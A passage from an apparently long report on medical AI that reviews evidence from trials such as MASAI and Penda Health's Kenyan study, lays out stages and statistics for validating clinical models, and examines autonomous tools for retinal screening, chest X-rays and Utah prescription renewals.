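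If lost skill caused that fall, it led doctors working without AI to find adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so it can't show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built up over thousands of procedures. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's prompt, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

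The possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the software's benefits while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, rates the evidence of benefit as strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested the software in randomised trials for both. Doctors could thus find more adenomas when the software is on, but fewer than they used to when it is off. The loss would matter most during a system failure, or for a doctor who moves to a hospital without the software.

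### The MASAI mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk.

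Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. This is a good test of supervision because a fast-growing cancer that both the software and the radiologists miss is likely to appear in this count.

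| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

On these figures, about 82 women in the AI group and about 93 in the other group had an interval cancer. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the researchers had set out to show only that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside that limit.

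The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Early treatment will prevent a dangerous cancer later for some women, but some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and these also count towards sensitivity. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

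AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. MASAI is strong evidence that this combination of software and radiologists is at least about as safe as two radiologists. The trial didn't measure how often a radiologist corrected the software.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a red alert if the model classifies something in them as wrong or harmful. The tool runs automatically, and officers can ignore it.

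Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an almost identical version in live use. Most of them worked for Penda or OpenAI. Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across about 40,000 visits.

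The later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured whether patients got better. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

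The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The researchers conclude that the effect lies between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

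Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave the AI group higher ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But the tool comments on those notes, so officers may have improved their notes more than their care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, so it had less room to improve than many other clinics.

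The officers' most common failing was not fully following good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and rated about 92% of them safe. Officers followed 19.5% of the 1,000 fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These figures imply that in at least 439 cases, officers departed without good reason from advice that the panel had rated safe. Some may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford the treatment.

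Individual patients can still benefit greatly. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent one child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Such cases could be too rare to change a 2% failure rate, and a diagnosis that matters months later wouldn't affect a result measured at 14 days.

### What separates the tools that helped

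One likely reason some tools helped more than others is that clinicians could check their advice more easily, though the studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to confirm this. When mammography software marks a suspicious spot, a radiologist can judge the spot in seconds. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues had to keep track of recovery rates across 60 patients, which few people can do in their heads. An officer at Penda might need to examine the patient again or order a test to check the advice.

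The task also matters. Specialists used MASAI's software for one narrow question that they answer all day, while AI Consult covered everything from fevers to high blood pressure. Those patients' recovery also depended on much besides the visit.

Advice must also arrive while the doctor can still act on it. Many of the Epic sepsis alerts in Houston came after the sepsis had begun, and good judgement cannot recover the lost time. AI Consult works on the notes during the visit.

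An AI tool can't help clinicians who don't consult it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 101 US physicians advised on real consultation cases with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Both groups with access to AI did better than the group without it, although some physicians in those groups never used it. The difference between users and non-users was even larger, but physicians chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. A tool that runs automatically, like AI Consult, doesn't rely on clinicians to ask for advice, but it can produce more alerts than they want to read.

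Hospitals can also ask clinicians to decide before they see the advice. This keeps their errors more independent of the model's and lets the hospital record how often the advice changes a decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Nigeria draft a care plan, then let them revise it after feedback from a language model.

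However, having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. MASAI's radiologists saw the software's marks as they read and still did well. Penda's officers wrote their notes before the tool commented on them, but patients did not clearly benefit. Judging first also takes more of the clinician's time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. Any examination that the software scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had picked it out. This approach did better than conventional reading, but two radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

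## What validation is needed before clinical use?

Clinicians catch only some of a model's mistakes, so a hospital needs evidence of how the model and its users perform together before relying on the tool. No single study provides that evidence. Testing starts with old records, which is cheap and can't hurt anyone. Trials that measure patients' health come late because they are slow and expose people to the model's errors.

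| Study | Design | Main measures | A result that should halt progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Old records from the source of the training data | AUC, calibration, sensitivity in each patient group | The AUC collapses when sick and healthy patients had the same scanners |
| External validation | Old records from the place that will use the tool | The same, plus net benefit | The tool does no better than treating everyone or no one |
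| Silent trial | Live patients, with the output hidden from staff | The same, plus missing inputs and the number and timing of alerts | Most alerts come too late to act on |
| Small supervised use | A few clinicians see the output, and a senior colleague checks their decisions | Responses to right and wrong advice, time taken, near misses | Clinicians repeatedly follow wrong advice |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets care with the tool | Deaths, complications, missed disease | Harm exceeds the agreed limit |
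| Monitoring | All patients, for as long as the tool is in use | Calibration, misses found by audit, alert rate | Misses exceed the agreed limit |

The halting results are examples, and a hospital should write down its own before each study starts, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

### Internal validation

Holding patients back for testing leaves fewer for training. Bootstrapping avoids this by using all the patients to build the model. A program then draws a new sample at random from the same patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and rebuilds the model on that sample. The rebuilt model's score on its own sample, minus its score on the original patients, estimates how much the original model's score overstates its performance. The program repeats this many times, and the developers subtract the average difference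 from the original score. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts muscle injuries in elite footballers, whose AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after this correction.

Developers can look for some shortcuts in data they already have, though bootstrapping doesn't reveal them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients on age, sex, build, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

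The test must also measure what clinicians need to know. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms Based on Electroencephalogram in Sleep Apnea Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of software that looks for interrupted breathing in recordings of brain waves. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy on short segments of a recording, and only two measured whether the software diagnosed the patient correctly.

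### External validation in the intended population

A test at another hospital is useful only if that hospital resembles the one that will use the tool. Sperrin and colleagues use the term targeted validation for estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it in one Manchester hospital and tested it in others nearby, so the tests are good evidence of its performance in Manchester but not in London. A later test in Australia and New Zealand adds little evidence for either city but would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney.

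This reasoning also implies that a model may not need external validation. If a hospital builds a model for its own patients from a large, recent sample, careful internal validation can reveal more than a test on another hospital's patients. The argument is sound but incomplete. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital always uses a model some time after testing it. Testing on patients from a later period than the training data therefore seems a reasonable minimum.

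When a model does worse at a new hospital, either the model is poor or the patients differ from those it was trained on. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to distinguish the two. They train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on the original patients' data. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data poorly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. They then score the diagnostic model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients.

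Failure on familiar patients is more serious than failure on unfamiliar ones. It suggests that the model memorised its training data or that the same inputs now imply a different risk, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues would investigate before using the model anywhere. If the model fails only on unfamiliar patients, the hospital might retrain it or have the software refuse those cases. The researchers applied their method to Dutch records of deaths after heart-valve replacement through a catheter. Sometimes the model did badly for one group of patients despite an acceptable overall score, and sometimes it worked as well for one group as it had originally despite a poor overall score.

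### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated in general, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the results implied that the AUC in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in that group could be anywhere from a quarter of the number predicted to nearly double it.

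That range is a prediction interval, which matters more to a hospital than the confidence interval that papers usually emphasise. In the sleep apnoea review, average sensitivity was 90%, with a confidence interval of 85% to 94% reflecting uncertainty about the average across studies. The prediction interval, which describes the sensitivity that might be found in a new setting, ran from 43% to 99%.

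*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, although many validated models perform poorly. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for declaring success when the AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, as some researchers do.

They argue that even dozens of good results can't guarantee the next one, but they don't rule out using models. They recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, and Sperrin and colleagues would simply have people say "validated for" a particular population and setting.

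Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validating a model requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients with reliable diagnoses, more than a small hospital can easily collect. Such a hospital has to rely on results from elsewhere, which are more reassuring if the model performed about equally well at many similar hospitals than if it performed very well at one.

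### How many cases rule out a rare error?

If a hospital tests a tool on 300 cases and finds no serious misses, it still can't rule out a true rate of just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cutoff for ruling out a rate. A service that handles 10,000 such cases a year could therefore still have nearly 100 serious misses.

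If a system has no misses in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

As with sensitivity, only patients who have the disease count towards n, so if 2% of patients have it, 300 cases require 15,000 patients. The cases must also be distinct. Running 30 written cases ten times each produces 300 answers, but can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one case in ten.

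### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether a tool is worth using, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit combines them in one figure:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients, and t the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine needless treatments for each ill patient treated. Each false alarm therefore subtracts t/(1 − t) = 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of what a true alarm adds.

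The earlier tool gives 180 true and 80 false alarms among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.180 − 0.080/9 = 0.171. Treating everyone gives 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111, and treating no one gives 0. The tool's advantage over treating everyone is therefore 0.060, equivalent to finding 60 more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

Whether the tool is worth using can depend on the threshold. If a missed case were so dangerous that doctors would treat at a 2% risk, treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.184 and using the tool 0.178, so the hospital would do better to treat everyone. The tool's value also depends on how common the disease is. In the clinic where only 2% of patients are ill, its net benefit at a 20% threshold is 0.018 − 0.098/4 = −0.007, which is worse than treating no one.

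Researchers usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, a review of models for a lung disease of premature babies, suggests using these curves to screen models before studying their effect on care. This is sensible because the calculation assumes that doctors act on every alarm and that treatment helps, and researchers can't confirm either assumption from old records.

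### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a frozen model runs on live patients while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat them. The trial shows whether the inputs arrive complete and on time, how many alerts staff would get, and how accurate the model is on current patients. A silent trial could have exposed the late sepsis alerts in Houston before anyone depended on them. But, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, it can't show whether a tool saves time or changes decisions, because those staff don't see the output.

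*AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to choose between models before paying for a randomised trial. It also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model. That estimate can be badly wrong if the records don't show why doctors chose a treatment, as happened with asthma and pneumonia.

Hiding the output raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that concealing predictions that might help a patient complicates informed consent. The practice can be defended on the grounds that patients get the same care they would have had without the model, and nobody yet knows whether its alerts help. This defense is weaker if a researcher can see from the results that a patient is deteriorating unnoticed. The team should decide in advance who may tell the ward staff in such a case,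 and exclude the patient's results after that point from the comparison.

There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) found in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* that these trials have had less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation. The review also found huge variation in methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The Project CANAIRI collaboration is drafting guidance, and its lead, Melissa McCradden, told mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

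### Supervised use and randomised trials

A small supervised study is the first stage at which the model can influence care. A few clinicians use the tool on real patients, and someone more senior reviews each decision before it takes effect. The aim is to find out whether the clinicians understand the output, how much time the tool takes and what they do when it is wrong. The study is too small to measure rare harms, and the extra supervision makes it safer than ordinary use will be.

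A randomised trial then tests whether patients benefit. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a tool is unreliable, because staff, seasons and treatments change too. Researchers often randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of patients, since a doctor who learns something from the tool may apply it to patients in the control group. This requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician treats m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many patients. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about twice as many.

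In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) propose two studies to follow tests on old records. The first would include at least 500 patients in normal clinical work and measure safety and usability. The second would be a trial at several centres, with at least 2,000 patients, to measure outcomes such as death and readmission.

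They defend the figure of 500 by noting that nearly three-quarters of existing trials are smaller. That shows the figure would raise the standard, but not that 500 patients are enough. If none of the 500 came to serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.6%. For many outcomes, 2,000 patients are also too few. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, as at Penda's clinics in Kenya, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. It would need more to account for patients who share a clinician.

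### Monitoring and stopping rules

Monitoring has to cover calibration as well as AUC. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its calibration worsened while its AUC showed no steady decline. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. A surgeon who relied on the predictions in 2011 might have refused patients who would very probably have survived.

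A stopping rule should state what the hospital will count, how often, and at what figure it will switch the tool off. Suppose software clears X-rays without a doctor, and earlier tests found disease on 1% of the films it cleared. Each month a radiologist rereads 300 randomly chosen cleared films, and the hospital stops the software if eight or more show disease. If the rate is still 1%, the chance of stopping the software needlessly is about 1% in any month and 13% over a year. If the rate has tripled, the chance of stopping it is 68% in the first month and about 90% within two. A limit of seven would catch the problem sooner but raise the chance of a needless stop to about a third per year.

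The first year after clearance deserves the closest attention. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance.

Hospitals also need someone with the authority to stop a tool, and staff who can still work without it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of what happens after deployment, found many papers that call for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do these things.

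### What the reporting guidelines cover

Four guidelines cover different parts of this sequence. TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper should report about developing or testing a prediction model, whether the model is a neural network or an older statistical formula. DECIDE-AI covers reports of early, small-scale use with real patients, including details of the users, their training and the errors that occurred. CONSORT-AI extends the general rules for reporting randomised trials with items such as the software version, how staff obtained the inputs and how they used the output. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols.

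According to Li and colleagues' sleep apnoea review, reviewers use the PROBAST+AI tool to rate a study's risk of bias and relevance in four areas: the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcomes, and the analysis. They judge a model's development separately from its validation. Silent trials still have no formal guidance of their own.

Poor reporting can prevent validation altogether. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* found 131 published models for this complication of pregnancy but could test only 24, partly because papers described the models badly and partly because the available records lacked some inputs. However, following a reporting guideline doesn't make a tool safe, since a complete and honest report may describe a tool that doesn't work.

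### How many tools reach each stage

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 8,532 AI studies in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial registry, up to April 2026. He classed 3,259 as tests on existing data, 1,802 as silent evaluations and 3,368 as tests of decision support in use. About 30% were randomised, and half had no more than 193 participants.

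These figures are approximate, because language models did most of the sorting. They placed more studies under ear, nose and throat medicine than under cancer, which is hard to believe. The count of silent evaluations also looks too high. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, reports that the review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found only 75, in 16 countries. Some of the gap could be because many registered studies are never published, but Rokach's classifier may also have counted as silent any study that observed patients without changing their care.

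Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 to a registered trial, 12 to a published one, and three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. They describe all 34 trials as prospective in their abstract but list four as retrospective in their breakdown. They found the trials through links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. In an earlier analysis by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, reported by MedTech Dive in 2024, 148 devices had some kind of prospective validation, but only 22 of those had been through a randomised trial. The two analyses defined evidence differently, but in both, few devices had undergone the strongest tests.

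Reviews of single diseases report similar results for models still in research. In the sleep apnoea review, all 27 studies used existing data and three included external validation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models for an infection in dialysis patients. Only one had external validation under a strict definition, and three did under a looser one. Nobody had tested any of the seven prospectively or measured their effect on patients.

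Tools for the same task can be at very different stages of validation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* ranks software that examines photographs of the retina by the best published evidence for each product. That evidence was a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, a silent trial for SELENA+, and only tests on old data for OphtAI. A hospital therefore can't rely on evidence about "AI for retinal screening" without checking which product was tested.

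### Extra requirements for language models and swarm methods

A language model that a hospital uses over the internet can change without any visible sign. Testers should record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and any documents the model can search, and treat a change in any of them as a new version. The hospital can also rerun a fixed set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

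Validators should run the model several times on each case and report both the average rate of unsafe answers and the share of cases with at least one. An average rate of 2% could mean that every patient has a small chance of getting an unsafe answer, or that one patient in 50 gets one every time.

Silent trials are harder to run for chatbots, because what a user types next depends on the last answer. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a compromise at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors made each decision about a patient awaiting surgery before asking the chatbot, then recorded whether it agreed, so its answers didn't affect care. But the study measured agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong, and couldn't show what they would have done if they had seen the answer first. A tool for the public also needs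 tests with members of the public, because much information was lost in conversation when Bean and colleagues ran such a test.

Swarm methods mainly need a fair comparison. A model tuned by a swarm optimiser should go through the same validation stages as any other model and be compared with one tuned by random search with the same tuning budget. A human swarm should be required to beat the simple average of its members' private estimates. Its results also depend on who its members are, so a trial with seven chest radiologists is weak evidence about a swarm of five general doctors, and researchers should repeat the test with several groups. In swarm learning, every merge creates a new model, so the hospitals should freeze one version, test it separately at each site, and compare it with a model trained by ordinary federated learning and with each hospital's own model.

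### When the software changes faster than the trial

The main objection to this sequence is that it takes years, while some software changes every month. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, and Rokach writes that AI trials often evaluate "moving targets". The trial in Kenya, for example, tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Requiring a full trial of each version would leave patients with older and possibly worse software.

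A hospital can update less often, keeping a tested version for a year even if the supplier releases twelve in that time. Its patients miss some improvements but avoid new errors that nobody has found yet. A known safety fault would still need an immediate correction.

Developers can also plan changes in advance. Abulibdeh and colleagues want them to state what they may alter and how they will test it, label every version, and define which events require renewed validation. A new threshold might need only a test on recent local records. A retrained model might need a silent run alongside the current one. A tool that moves from advising doctors to advising patients would need a new trial, because its users and the consequences of its mistakes would have changed.

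Researchers can also test the updating process by randomising clinics to a service whose software changes under fixed rules. The result would then apply to the service, not just to a version that has since been replaced. However, average results across many versions can hide one that performs badly.

The objection is a convincing argument against running a new outcome trial for every update, but not against running any. Much of what a trial establishes, such as whether doctors act on the advice in time and whether earlier treatment helps, doesn't change with each release. Some of it may change, though, because doctors can become less watchful when a model is more accurate.

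Even the quicker checks take time, because ruling out a 1% rate of serious misses requires about 300 cases of the disease with no serious miss. A hospital that sees 300 such patients a year can't collect that many new cases between monthly updates. It would have to accept updates less often, pool its results with other hospitals, or rely on old cases that may no longer resemble its current patients.

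## Where may software already decide alone, and what do regulators require?

Most medical software needs a clinician's agreement before it affects a patient, but regulators have allowed a few exceptions. In some US clinics, software screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor looking at the photographs. In Europe, a company is allowed to sell software that reports some normal chest X-rays by itself. Utah is testing software that is meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, although doctors were still approving each renewal in October 2026.

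### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to diagnose diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. It was the first system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US have eye examinations as often as recommended.

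IDx-DR tests for more than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina, in people with diabetes who are 22 or over and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks whether they are sharp and show the right area. Other networks then detect signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final model combines the results. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and guidelines recommend re-examining the others in a year.

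Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The researchers froze the software and enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated it after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina's thickness, and a specialist reading centre graded the images. The table covers the 852 patients with a completed grading.

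| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images unreadable | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity went down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target. Another 40 patients had no completed grading. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would be 80.7%.

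About 4% of the patients whom the system cleared had the disease. But it detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form, and a patient with a milder form usually has time to be diagnosed at the next yearly examination. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Even an imperfect examination is likely to help patients who would otherwise have none.

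The system can also fail to give a result. In the trial, staff retook poor photographs and used drops to widen the pupils of 23.6% of patients. The images of 33 patients were still unreadable, and ten of those patients had the disease. Sensitivity would fall to 83% if a clinic treated all 33 as healthy, whereas 88% of the patients with disease would get a referral if it sent all 33 to a specialist.

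The software can miss other eye diseases because it isn't looking for them. It did not flag six of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. Patients need to know that a negative result can't replace a full eye examination.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, accepts liability for mistakes by contract, which it calls exceptional. This is reasonable, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't check the system's answer. This arrangement also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to limit the system to patients for whom it works.

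### How retinal screening has performed since

Later studies have found that the software rarely misses serious disease but often can't read the photographs or overestimates the severity. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not take usable photographs for 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. Among the patients it graded, it overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%.

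These conditions were harder than the trial's. The staff did not use eye drops and could not retake a picture once the software had rejected it. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result. The study also included children and people who already had retinopathy, two groups the FDA authorisation does not cover. Practice greatly reduced rejections. The software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth.

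In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two specialists agreed with all 795 "no disease" results, but they graded the same photographs as the software, so the study could not detect disease that the photographs didn't show. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that IDx-DR detected 141 of 142 patients who needed a referral. It also referred 191 who didn't, so more than half of the referrals were unnecessary. A specialist examines referred patients before any treatment, but the unnecessary referrals use up appointments that are often scarce.

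Other products may be worse at recognising bad photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different system in India, where human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The software accepted nearly all of these, including eyes with cataracts that obscured the retina. It found only 78.9% of the eyes that needed a referral. Some results from a system that gives one for every photograph are guesses, even if it looks more convenient than IDx-DR.

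Some evidence suggests that autonomous screening reaches more patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. It is less certain whether this prevents vision loss because, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, most of the evidence on AI for retinopathy concerns diagnostic accuracy.

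### Reporting normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal. A radiologist reads all the others, so the software doesn't have to diagnose disease.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink sent 1,090 of the abnormal ones to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the normal ones. The original hospital reports had mentioned an abnormality in only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, though the radiologists who wrote them may have left out some findings as unimportant.

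On these figures, ten of the 130 X-rays that the software cleared were abnormal, or about 8%. The researchers classed only one of the ten as having a critical finding. Because the software cleared X-rays cautiously to keep misses low, radiologists would still have had to read more than nine-tenths of them. In a clinic where most patients are healthy, it could clear a larger share, and fewer of the X-rays it cleared would be abnormal.

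Delegation is harder to justify for X-rays than for retinal screening. A patient with diabetes should have another eye examination within a year, but a patient with a "normal" X-ray is not scheduled for another. If the software misses an early tumour, doctors may not find it until the patient has symptoms. An X-ray can also show many different diseases, so "normal" is a much broader claim than "no more than mild retinopathy".

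### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain laws while a company tests a new product. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions for $4. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190 and answers questions about side effects and changes in health, and the software checks the patient's prescription history. The chatbot can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

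Doctors are supposed to reduce their oversight in stages. They approve the first 250 requests in each class of medicine before anything goes to the pharmacy, then review the next 1,000 after they are sent. After that, the software refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 requests, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%.

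Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal in Utah's pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had described the pilot at its launch as working without physician involvement. Utah has therefore permitted autonomous renewal in principle but has little or no experience of it.

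In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the other 9%. So in about six or seven of every 100 cases, the software acting alone would have renewed a medicine when a doctor wanted to check something first. Doctors also thought 31% of the cases it passed to them didn't need their attention. These doctors worked for Doctronic and judged most cases from information the software had gathered.

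Later figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, citing data that journalists obtained from the state. Some of the others may have been for medicines not on the list, or patients may have abandoned them. In 13 of the renewals that independent doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is about 2% if they reviewed all of the nearly 600, and more if they reviewed fewer. Doctronic says that its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no harm.

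### Criticism of the Utah pilot

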